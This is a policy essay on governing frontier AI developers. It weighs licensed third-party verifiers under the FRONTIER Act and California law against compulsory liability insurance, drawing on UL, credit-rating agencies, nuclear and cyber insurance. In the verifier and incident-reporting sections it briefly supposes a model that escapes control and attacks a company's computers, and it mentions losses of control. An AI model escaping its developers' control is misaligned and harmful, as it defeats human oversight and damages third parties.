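Fathom backed an earlier version of California's SB 813 that would have shielded developers from lawsuits for harm if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed for the session, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill with that number on 9 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes the signed law as setting criteria for designating verifiers and does not mention a shield. The Transparency Coalition gives a similarly modest account, in which a state agency will convene working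 groups to develop standards and procedures.

The liability shield was the most contentious part of the earlier bill, for good reason. A developer that might have to pay for any harm has reason to look for every precaution worth its cost. With a shield, as Weil points out, it needs to take only the precautions that earn the shield. Victims of a verifier's mistake would also be unable to sue for the harm they suffered. Connecticut chose a milder arrangement in which certification helps a company defend itself in court but doesn't rule out liability.

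### Who pays the tester?

Under most of these plans, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. Supporters defend this by pointing to UL, whose mark people trust on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for its tests. They argue that if UL can stay honest while relying on its customers' fees, an AI verifier should be able to as well.

Weil thinks the history of UL supports the opposite conclusion. The laboratory earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money whenever it passed something dangerous. He grants that UL still works now that manufacturers pay it, but he thinks this is because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn. Buyers therefore want safe toasters, and manufacturers want a test that buyers trust. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who neither built nor bought the model. If a model escapes control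 and attacks a company's computers, that company may never have had a chance to choose a safer model.

Manufacturers were already paying UL for labels while insurers were its main backers, so taking money from the firms it tested did not ruin it. The insurers had money at risk, and that seems to have been what mattered. They also supervised UL, so it developed without a government to set its goals or license it. An AI verifier would have a government licence in place of the insurers, and the scheme depends on the licence working about as well as they did.

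Weil's point about customers is also not clear-cut. A fire that starts in a cheap lamp can spread to the neighbours, and few buyers can judge the wiring. Some AI harm also falls on the buyer. A bank whose chatbot gives wrong answers will lose customers, and would probably pay more for a model that a respected laboratory had tested. UL is therefore a fairly good precedent for dealing with faulty AI advice.

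But verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would assess only catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Few of the victims would be the developer's customers, so customers give the developer the least reason to want a strict test for this kind of harm. Yet the bill relies on the developer to pay for the assessment.

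Verifiers would also have very few clients. UL sold labels by the million, so losing one manufacturer's business would have done it little harm. The FRONTIER Act covers what one of its sponsors, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, calls "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A verifier with three clients of similar size would risk a third of its income each time it wrote a harsh report. This risk would remain even if every verifier avoided the usual conflicts of interest, such as owning a client's shares.

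Weil prefers testers who answer to whoever pays for the damage. His example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. It rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, a feature that does little for the buyer but saves money for the insurer who would have to compensate the pedestrian. He would require AI developers to carry liability insurance so that their insurers had a similar reason to fund testing.

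### The credit-rating agencies

Critics of the verifier model often compare it with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so they could go to the most generous one. This put pressure on the other agencies to be generous too. Weil expects AI verifiers to behave the same way. Competition is meant to make verifiers better, but they would be competing for customers who want to pass easily.

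Shopping around for a verifier makes a dangerous model more likely to be approved, even when nobody is corrupt. Suppose five verifiers each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer that picks one at random has a 10 percent chance of getting its dangerous model approved. If it can consult all five first and hire the most favourable, that chance rises to 41 percent, because the chance that all five would refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent.

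The FRONTIER Act would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a favourable report. The government would receive each report when the developer does, so the developer could not discard a bad one unnoticed and try another verifier. The Under Secretary would write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding. For the separate annual audit, the bill already forbids financial ties between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the result. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and because redacted reports become public, it could see beforehand which verifiers had been lenient with its competitors.

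The credit-rating comparison understates one weakness of the verifier model. Investors who read the ratings lost money when the ratings were wrong, so they had a reason to demand better ones, but this was not enough to keep the agencies strict. Most people at risk from an AI catastrophe have no dealings with the verifier, so they can put even less pressure on it.

Supporters answer that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. The July text requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved fall short of the bill's safety benchmark. The verifier can avoid revocation by showing that it identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer failed to act. This rule is well designed because it rewards verifiers for recording faults in writing.

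Weil replies that the answer is circular. A government able to tell good verification from bad would need technical experts who could withstand pressure from powerful companies, and with such experts it would have much less need for private verifiers. This overstates the problem, since checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer people than doing all of it. The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. But when two verifiers disagree, the government would still have to decide which is right. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the office that would have to do this and write most of the rules.

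A harder problem is that the government may have little evidence for judging verifiers. Fathom wants them to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", which is sensible when outcomes are frequent, as house fires are. But if the models approved by a careless verifier together carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be an 82 percent chance of no catastrophe in twenty years. Until one happened, the verifier's record would look as good as its strictest competitor's.

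Reports of near misses could fill part of the gap. Under the bill, developers would have 72 hours to report events such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over the model. A verifier whose clients kept having such incidents could lose its licence before anyone died, so good incident reporting makes the threat of withdrawal much more credible.

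The other answer is reputation. The Transparency Coalition compares verifiers to accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came to light. The market can therefore destroy an auditor, but Andersen approved the accounts despite having a valuable reputation to protect. The leading credit-rating agencies survived the 2008 financial crisis and still dominate their business. Reputation seems to punish auditors late and unevenly. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, the accounting writer Germer (2026) wants developers to keep records at the time of each decision and verifiers to be truly independent, because otherwise oversight begins too late.

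The FRONTIER Act would also stop people harmed in a catastrophe from suing a licensed verifier that had assessed the model, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. They would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. One argument for some protection is that a single lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a small firm, so few might take the work without it. But immunity this broad would leave a verifier with little to lose except its licence and reputation. Weil complains that nobody in the verifier model has money at stake, and the bill closely fits that description.

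Some of these problems could be fixed without insurance. A government could keep charging developers for verification but assign the verifiers itself, so that a verifier would not lose a client by writing a harsh report. None of the laws and bills described here is known to do this. Assignment would remove the cause of the credit-rating problem, though it would not solve the shortage of expertise in government. It seems a better first change to the FRONTIER Act than more rules about disclosing conflicts of interest.

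### What an AI auditor can check

An electrical safety test has a pass mark. A laboratory can apply a set voltage to an appliance for a set time and check whether the insulation holds. A second laboratory testing an identical appliance should get the same result, and a manufacturer that disputes a result can ask for a retest. How much of an AI audit works this way depends on what the auditor is examining.

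A company's documents are the easiest thing to audit. An auditor can compare the company's published safety framework with its records and interview staff to check whether it ran the promised tests before release, whether the responsible executive saw the results, and whether it reported its incidents. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit is mostly work of this kind, and so are the "covered" audits in California's new laws, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Accountants have long done similar work. Such an audit only establishes whether the company kept its promises, and two competent auditors should usually agree on that.

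Testing an AI company's security is the closest equivalent to testing electrical goods in a laboratory. An auditor can check who can access a model's weights and hire people to try to steal them. A successful theft proves that the company's security failed and shows how, much as the explosion of the gas generator at UL proved that it was unsafe. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, since a better-funded thief might succeed.

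Tests of the model itself are much less settled. A verifier can read the developer's results or run its own tests, such as whether a model will help with a weapon. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge. Building tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains "notoriously difficult". Assessors also struggle to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and there is little agreement about the main risks and how they might arise. A verifier can therefore report that a model scored 70 on a test without anyone knowing whether a model with that score is safe.

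Agreed standards would help, but few exist. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised one is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is now updating it. It advises organisations on managing risk but sets no pass mark for a model. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's audit laws, arguing in part that the state would create its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. The concern about duplicated rules is fair, but it is a weaker argument for waiting, because auditors can already check documents and security.

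The FRONTIER Act supplies a benchmark of its own: a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. In its simplest form this means:

benefits > probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe

Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $50 billion of benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent. A verifier who puts the chance at 1 percent would approve it and one who puts it at 10 percent would not, and no existing test could show which was right. The result depends just as much on the estimated benefits. If the developer persuaded its verifier that the model was worth $200 billion, the model would pass even with a 19 percent chance of the same catastrophe.

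Fathom praises the bill for setting "one public standard" and leaving the methods to competing verifiers. But the standard is so loose that the result would depend almost entirely on the opinion of a verifier chosen by the developer. An electrical laboratory under pressure from a client can point to a measured voltage, while an AI verifier would have only its own estimate to defend. Who pays for certification therefore matters more for AI than for electrical goods.

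UL also started without settled standards and learned what to require by finding out how products failed. An AI laboratory could begin the same way, by testing whatever it can safely break, such as the defences around a model's weights or the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping criminals. It could record which attacks worked, make developers fix those weaknesses, and turn the results into minimum requirements, with tests that other laboratories can repeat.

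## When does insurance make an activity safer?

An insurer that must pay for a company's accidents has a good reason to prevent them, but the company has less reason to be careful once it is insured. Weil wants insurers to fund AI testing because he expects their vigilance to outweigh any loss of care by the companies they insure. In older industries, insurers' vigilance has sometimes outweighed that loss, but not always.

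### How insurers reduce harm

Insurers use much the same methods in every line of business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how they charge safer customers lower premiums and inspect or monitor customers to assess their risk. They can require particular precautions, turn away customers who won't take them, and reject claims from customers who broke the terms. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance market, and so has a professional interest in the subject, though the company did not fund the research.

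Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, every accident it prevents adds to its profit, even though accidents are why people buy insurance. Lower losses also let it charge less than its competitors, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that private insurers can sometimes regulate better than the government. Insurers already collect and sort the information a regulator would need. Government officials usually know no more than anyone else and, as a shorter version written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts it, "are not paid for performance". In their housing example, most buyers can't tell how well a house would withstand high wind or an earthquake, and the US federal government largely leaves building standards to states and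 towns. An insurer that covers thousands of similar houses has the records and the motive to find out.

### How it increases harm

Moral hazard is hard to measure, because drivers who expect to have accidents may buy more insurance. The economist Sarit Weisburd avoided this problem by studying drivers in Israel, where employers often provide car insurance as a job benefit, so the employer determines the cover. In one insurer's records from 2001 to 2008, taking $100 off what an accident would cost the driver raised the probability of an accident by 3.4 to 3.7 percentage points, an increase of more than a fifth.

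Economists have long recommended two partial remedies, which *On the Road Again* traces to Kenneth Arrow and Mark Pauly. The insurer can leave part of the loss with the customer or watch the customer more closely. Shavell concluded in 1979 that the best amount of cover is between partial and full.

Israeli drivers still risked being injured themselves. A company insured against claims by other people may not face even that risk, so moral hazard is usually worse in liability insurance. Abraham's *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* calls the law's attitude toward liability insurance "ambivalent" because an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay the victim in full, but is also less afraid of having to.

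*Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) examines how insurance can also change the behaviour of people who never signed the contract. Kidnappers may expect a bigger ransom if they know that a victim is insured, and so may criminals who lock a company's files and demand payment. The usual remedies, such as premiums and deductibles (the first part of a loss, which the customer bears), work poorly here because they act on the customer rather than the criminal. Kidnap insurers have nonetheless made serious efforts to limit the problem, and some scholars think they could do so only because a few firms dominate the market.

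Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz answered Ben-Shahar and Logue in 2022. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but they regard most of this as repairing a problem that the insurer's own policy created. If insurance makes a factory owner careless and an inspector then makes the owner careful again, nobody is safer than before. They argue that insurers face many obstacles to reducing risk below what it would have been without insurance.

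The two sides also disagree about competition. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of Ben-Shahar and Logue's article presents competition as key to motivating insurers to reduce risk. Abraham and Schwarcz point out that an insurer that spends money making a customer safer may then lose the customer to a competitor, which can charge less because the work is already done.

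Much of the dispute is about what to compare insurance with. Ben-Shahar and Logue often compare it with a government regulator, and Abraham and Schwarcz with the same activity uninsured. The second comparison is the better test of whether insurance makes an activity safer. But the result depends on how careful companies are without insurance, and many uninsured companies are not careful at all.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

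Trout builds a framework on this point. A company that already bore the full cost of its accidents and judged the risks correctly would take every precaution worth its price, so insurance could only make it more careless. The possible gain from insurance therefore depends on how distorted the company's incentives already were. How much of that gain insurers achieve depends on whether they can see what their customers do and get them to change it.

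The best-known distortion is judgment-proofness, which arises when a company is too poor to pay for the worst harm it could do. With insurance, such a company pays towards that harm through yearly premiums, before any harm occurs. Trout cites strong evidence of the problem from environmental disasters, and a 2019 study of oil drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

Wealthy companies can also have bad incentives. A company may expect the government to rescue it, or leave safety research to its competitors. Managers who stay in a job for only a few years can ignore a disaster likely to happen once in fifty years with little risk to themselves. Insurers can face these pressures too, but regulators make them plan for rare losses. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence, so that its chance of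 failing in any year is no more than about 1 in 200.

Trout expects insurance to do the most good for large accidents that hurt outsiders. Trout and Weil both argue that these people can't protect themselves by buying a safer product. Studies of pollution fit this pattern fairly well. Insurance seems to have reduced the harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it seems to have done little good for small, frequent releases and sometimes to have made things worse.

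Insurers also have to make the effort to reduce risk. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones, since a single claim could spoil the insurer's results for the year. Specialist insurers do better than general ones because they know the industry they insure. Mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, have the best record, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that they can work well. One example is the nineteenth-century factory mutuals that insisted on sprinklers.

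An insurer can't manage a risk it hasn't noticed. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers, by contrast, came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well because they had long included epidemics in their models. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

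### An invented example

Whether insurance makes an activity safer depends heavily on the terms of the policy, as an example with made-up figures shows. A firm is worth $50 billion, counting everything its owners would lose if it failed. Each year it has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $500 billion. A precaution that costs $0.2 billion a year would cut the chance to 0.1 percent.

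The precaution is worth far more to society than it costs:

(0.2% − 0.1%) × $500 billion = $0.5 billion a year

But the firm can't lose more than it has. It would itself save 0.1 percent of $50 billion, or $50 million a year, so it declines to spend $200 million.

Suppose the law requires the firm to carry $300 billion of liability insurance, and the premium equals the insurer's expected payout. The firm pays 0.2 percent of $300 billion, or $0.6 billion a year, without the precaution and $0.3 billion with it. A disaster would still bankrupt the firm, because the damage exceeds the cover and the firm's own wealth combined, so the precaution also saves the firm the same $0.05 billion as before.

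| Insurance | Saving on premium | Saving on the firm's own loss | Total saving per year | Does it buy the precaution for $0.2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.05 billion | $0.05 billion | No |
| $300 billion, priced to risk | $0.30 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.35 billion | Yes |
| $100 billion, priced to risk | $0.10 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.15 billion | No |
| $300 billion, flat premium | $0 | $0.05 billion | $0.05 billion | No |

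The flat premium doesn't get the firm to take the precaution because the insurer charges the same either way. The smaller policy is priced accurately but covers too little, because the firm needs at least $150 billion of cover before the precaution pays for itself.

No insurer sells that much cover. Trout estimates that the largest single policies cover a few billion dollars, and thinks that a company holding several could reach $20 billion at most. With $20 billion of cover, the firm in the example would save only $70 million a year. For a disaster this large, an accurate premium isn't enough by itself to make the activity safer.

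An insurer could instead refuse to cover the firm unless it took the precaution. This costs the insurer nothing if the firm can't get cover elsewhere without the same condition and can't go without insurance. If insurance were optional, the firm would never buy the $300 billion policy, because it would be spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year to cover debts that it could otherwise escape by going bankrupt. This is the usual argument for making such insurance compulsory.

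The same firm can show moral hazard if the possible loss is smaller. Suppose an accident would cost $40 billion, which the firm could pay, and a precaution costing $20 million a year cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. If the firm is uninsured, the precaution reduces its expected loss by 0.1 percent of $40 billion, or $40 million a year, so it takes the precaution. If it then buys full cover at a flat premium, the precaution no longer saves it money, so it stops paying for it and the chance of an accident doubles.

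A deductible of $25 billion would solve this, since the firm would again save $25 million a year by being careful. But the firm would then pay for most of the accident itself. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that a deductible is better described as an absence of insurance than as a way insurance improves safety, and they are clearly right in this case.

### Cars

Car insurers have nearly ideal conditions for pricing risk, because they have millions of similar customers and plenty of accidents to count. Many now offer a device that records how a customer drives. Trout cites an American study in which the drivers who agreed to monitoring were already safer than average, and then became 30 percent safer. Monitoring therefore works against the moral hazard that Weisburd found in Israel, but the drivers who refuse it probably need it most.

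The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, American insurers' best-known contribution to road safety, publishes crash ratings as well as the pedestrian ratings that Weil admires. It also studies improvements such as headlights that don't dazzle oncoming drivers. This work does not depend on pricing each driver's risk. An individual driver couldn't pay for such research. A carmaker could, but its competitors might copy the results, and buyers would have less reason to believe its ratings. Insurers can share the cost and recover it through smaller claims. They also campaigned for a law requiring airbags in new cars.

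*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) says this work contributed to the 90 percent fall in American road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. The work surely helped, but roads, cars, medical care and the law also changed over that period, and nobody has worked out how much of the fall was due to insurers. The ratings are better evidence for a narrower claim, that insurers will pay for public safety research when they can organise themselves to share the cost. Trout concedes that such cooperation is the exception.

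### Nuclear power

Nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from. In the early days of the industry, utilities were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers were unwilling to provide it. Congress broke the deadlock with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made insurance compulsory, limited what the industry could owe, and had the government stand behind the rest. Operators later took over much of the government's part. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* describes how the money for damage outside a plant was arranged in 2022:

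1. The owner of each site bought $450 million of cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average premium was about $1.3 million a year.
2. If the damage went beyond that, all the operators would pay equal shares, up to about $131 million for every reactor they owned. With 95 reactors, this came to about $12.45 billion.
3. If that was still not enough, the operators would pay up to 5 percent more, or about $6.6 million a reactor.
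4. Congress would decide how to deal with anything left over.

The industry would therefore have paid at most about $13.5 billion for an accident. If the damage had reached $100 billion, Congress or the victims would have had to cover more than $86 billion.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends capping liability on the grounds that a cap set well above a company's wealth keeps premiums affordable and removes little deterrence, because bankruptcy already limits what the company can pay. This reasoning is sound for a cap on a single company, but the American nuclear cap applies to the whole industry. The operator that caused an accident would pay the same share per reactor as every other operator, which for a large utility is far less than it could afford. In theory this creates considerable moral hazard, but an operator's strongest financial reason to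 be careful is probably that an accident could ruin its own plant.

Sharing the bill for accidents also gives nuclear companies good reason to care how others run their plants. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.3 billion for an accident at somebody else's plant. Operators monitor one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Their mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, requires its members to belong to the institute. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

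American Nuclear Insurers also employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants regularly, and adds a surcharge to the premium based on what they find. The engineers' ratings agree reasonably well with the federal regulator's reports and with the institute's own safety scores. So the insurers appear able to tell a safer plant from a more dangerous one, which is the main thing missing from the invented example with the flat premium.

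Nuclear insurers may also have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government report had put it at once in 20,000. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked back at actual events in 1992, the insurers' figure proved much closer. Their higher figure may partly reflect ordinary caution, because insurers charge extra when they are unsure, and premiums must also cover expenses and profit. Still, a regulator who relied on the official figure would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about fifty.

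Critical safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%. Trout credits this "in no small part" to insurers, which probably overstates their role. Insurance had been compulsory for 22 years when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and the large improvement came after that accident. The operators' institute, which is not an insurer, and the threat of federal action if it failed both seem to deserve more of the credit. Nuclear power is good evidence that insurers can inspect and price a rare danger, but only alongside a strong regulator and operators who fear for their industry's future.

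### Computer security

The US government once hoped that cyber insurance, which covers the cost of data theft, computer attacks and similar incidents, would lead companies to improve their defences. The market grew after a 2002 California law required companies to tell people when somebody had stolen their personal information. Customers began to sue, and companies wanted cover for the legal bills. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market further. Officials expected insurers to find out which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

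*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) finds that cyber insurance helps companies pay for incidents and avoid liability for them, but "does little to actually strengthen their cybersecurity". Schwarcz is also the law professor who, with Abraham, criticised the general theory that insurance makes activities safer.

Insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data while doing so badly, or that it required a second proof of identity at login while leaving out some old accounts. Checking the answers properly would have required expensive technical tests of every customer's network. Most insurers instead set the price by a company's revenue and industry. A customer that improved its security therefore paid the same as before, as in the flat-premium case.

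Attackers also change their methods when defences improve, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led them to raise prices steeply. Spreading policies across countries and industries gives an insurer limited protection, because its customers use the same few operating systems and cloud services, and one flaw could hit a large share of them at once. Many insurers now exclude the attacks they fear most, such as those by foreign governments or on critical infrastructure.

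Trout is more hopeful. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and have agreed on a few precautions that every customer must take, including the second proof of identity. The business is also profitable. In 2017, insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their cyber premiums in claims and related costs, even though the NotPetya attack alone cost them about $3 billion. Trout blames the later losses largely on the pandemic, which sent millions of employees home to work on poorly protected computers. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation if the surge began in 2019.

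Profits are also weak evidence of safety. An insurer can make money by charging its customers enough as a group, even if it cannot tell which of them are careful. Trout accepts this but replies that crude premiums still rise as a company grows, and so discourage it from taking on too much risky business. This is a benefit, though a tax on revenue would have much the same effect. The scanning and the compulsory precautions are more promising because they address the fault that Schwarcz and Wolff identified, but they arrived late. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and did so without developing a proper way to verify customers' defences.

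Cyber insurance has made some companies less likely to learn from an attack. After an incident, insurers sometimes supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, in case a written report helps someone sue it. This reduces what the insurer pays but leaves the security weakness in place. Such tactics save insurers the most money when a lawsuit depends on whether the company was negligent.

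Trout contrasts this with American laws of the 1910s that made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers then had little to gain from hiding the causes, and sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery must account for some of that, but the reasoning is persuasive, because an insurer that can't avoid paying a claim by disputing fault can save money only by preventing the injury.

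Fear of lawsuits also helps explain why cyber insurers never assembled the data that officials had counted on, because detailed records of an attack could be used as evidence against the customer. In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, a federal law provided for the government itself to collect reports of attacks on critical infrastructure.

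## Could insurers hold AI developers to safe practice?

Insurers have so far responded to AI mainly by deciding what they won't cover. Most business policies used not to mention AI, so they covered accidents involving it by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" with what happened about twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had not accounted for in their prices. They excluded those losses and began to sell separate cyber policies. They are now doing the same with AI, but more quickly.

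In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording that most American liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI from a general liability policy (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. Regulators approved over 80 percent of the requests.

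Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that 2,369 state-level filings of such exclusions were in force by 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. The count comes from a firm that sells insurance, and a clause filed in forty states presumably counts forty times. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that in March 2026 over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that act with little or no supervision, was still in silent cover. So insurers clearly want to be able to exclude AI, but nobody has shown how many customers have lost cover.

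Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because the person suing it alleged that it used AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. The head of the insurance broker Marsh expects broad exclusions to cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (quoted in Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

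The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of corporate policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A company needs only one policy to cover each loss, so an exclusion in one policy doesn't necessarily leave the loss uninsured. For example, a company's general liability policy might pay for a broken leg even if its cyber policy doesn't. CSIS, however, treats the 90 exclusions as a sign that insurers are retreating.

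### What insurers sell, and to whom

A small market for AI-specific insurance has appeared. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when an AI system's measured performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla AI covers errors, invented answers and regulatory violations, up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million in cover to customers whose AI agents meet its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes outside tests every quarter. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

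Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI or build products on another company's model, but even these businesses may find gaps in their cover. AXA XL's AI policy covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a firm whose staff use ChatGPT isn't covered. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the company that supplied the model. This protects the insurer from thousands of simultaneous claims, but it leaves customers without cover for the failures they have the least control over.

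Frontier developers can buy much less insurance than they need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. They also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to what that customer paid it in the previous twelve months, although the large developers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers.

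Such low limits also weaken insurers' interest in safety. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that OpenAI's insurers must pay the full $300 million. Their expected loss is $3 million a year, so they have little reason to spend more than that on engineers to prevent a payout, even though OpenAI has far more to lose than they do.

### What the sellers claim

AIUC has done more than any other firm to promote AI insurance. Fortune (2025) reports that its co-founders include Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, who was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which AIUC led, has 37 authors, including Weil and people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. It compares AIUC-1 with three other standards and discloses the conflict of interest.

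AIUC's estimate that good insurance could be worth $200 billion to the American economy over ten years is weak evidence. The company started with an International Monetary Fund forecast that depends partly on a score for how well prepared each country is for AI. It assumed that insurance could raise the American score from 0.71 to 0.79, which the calculation does not test, and worked out what the difference would be worth.

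The company's accident figures are more useful. From 2023 to 2025, its index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, so the total roughly quadrupled. But its index of use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

Comparing accidents between certified agents and similar uncertified ones would give better evidence, but AIUC-1 dates only from 2025, so there has been little time to collect it. Other sources also have a stake in what they argue. Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, sponsored the CSIS paper that recommends them. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports a warning from Erin Kenneally that many companies have lost AI cover without knowing it. Kenneally runs a business that supplies evidence to insurers.

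### Four ways to insure AI developers

Proposals for insuring developers differ mainly in the size of loss they cover, and most borrow something from nuclear power.

| Proposal | Losses covered | Who pays | What it takes from nuclear insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's compulsory liability cover | Harm to others that private capital can pay for | Ordinary insurers | Compulsory cover and, for larger losses, a bill shared by every developer |
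| Trout's narrow mandate | Catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude | One specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers | The operators' mutual and the insurers' joint pool |
| CSIS's layered backstop | Very large losses from a single failure | Private cover, then the industry, then the federal government | The same three layers in the same order |
| Catastrophe bonds | A disaster defined in advance, up to the amount raised | Investors | Nothing; the model is hurricane and earthquake insurance |

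Weil would amend the FRONTIER Act to replace the verifier with an insurer. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims, and insurers would judge which developers were safe. A policy would cover the developer's whole business for a year. A new frontier training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more when they could not tell how risky a system was, so a developer could lower its premium by making its models easier to examine.

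Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too. Besides the shared bill, Weil suggests a government backstop like the one for terrorism, and punitive damages for near misses. Suppose a careless practice produces 50 near misses for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A court would add $20 billion to the damages in each near-miss case, so that the developer paid for the risk before a catastrophe happened. But nobody knows the true ratio, and few developers could pay many such awards. The prospect of a $20 billion penalty would also give developers a powerful reason to hide near misses, and incident reporting depends on developers disclosing them.

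Trout would start with catastrophes and leave routine harms to the ordinary market. A mutual would help by having enough at stake to study how disasters might happen, inspect its members and insist on safeguards. With only a few members, it couldn't spread a huge loss very far, and Trout doesn't claim that it could. Trout would not let developers meet the requirement with captive insurers, which aren't independent enough to act as a check on their parent companies. If the developers refused to form a mutual, the government could make insurers create a joint company to cover them.

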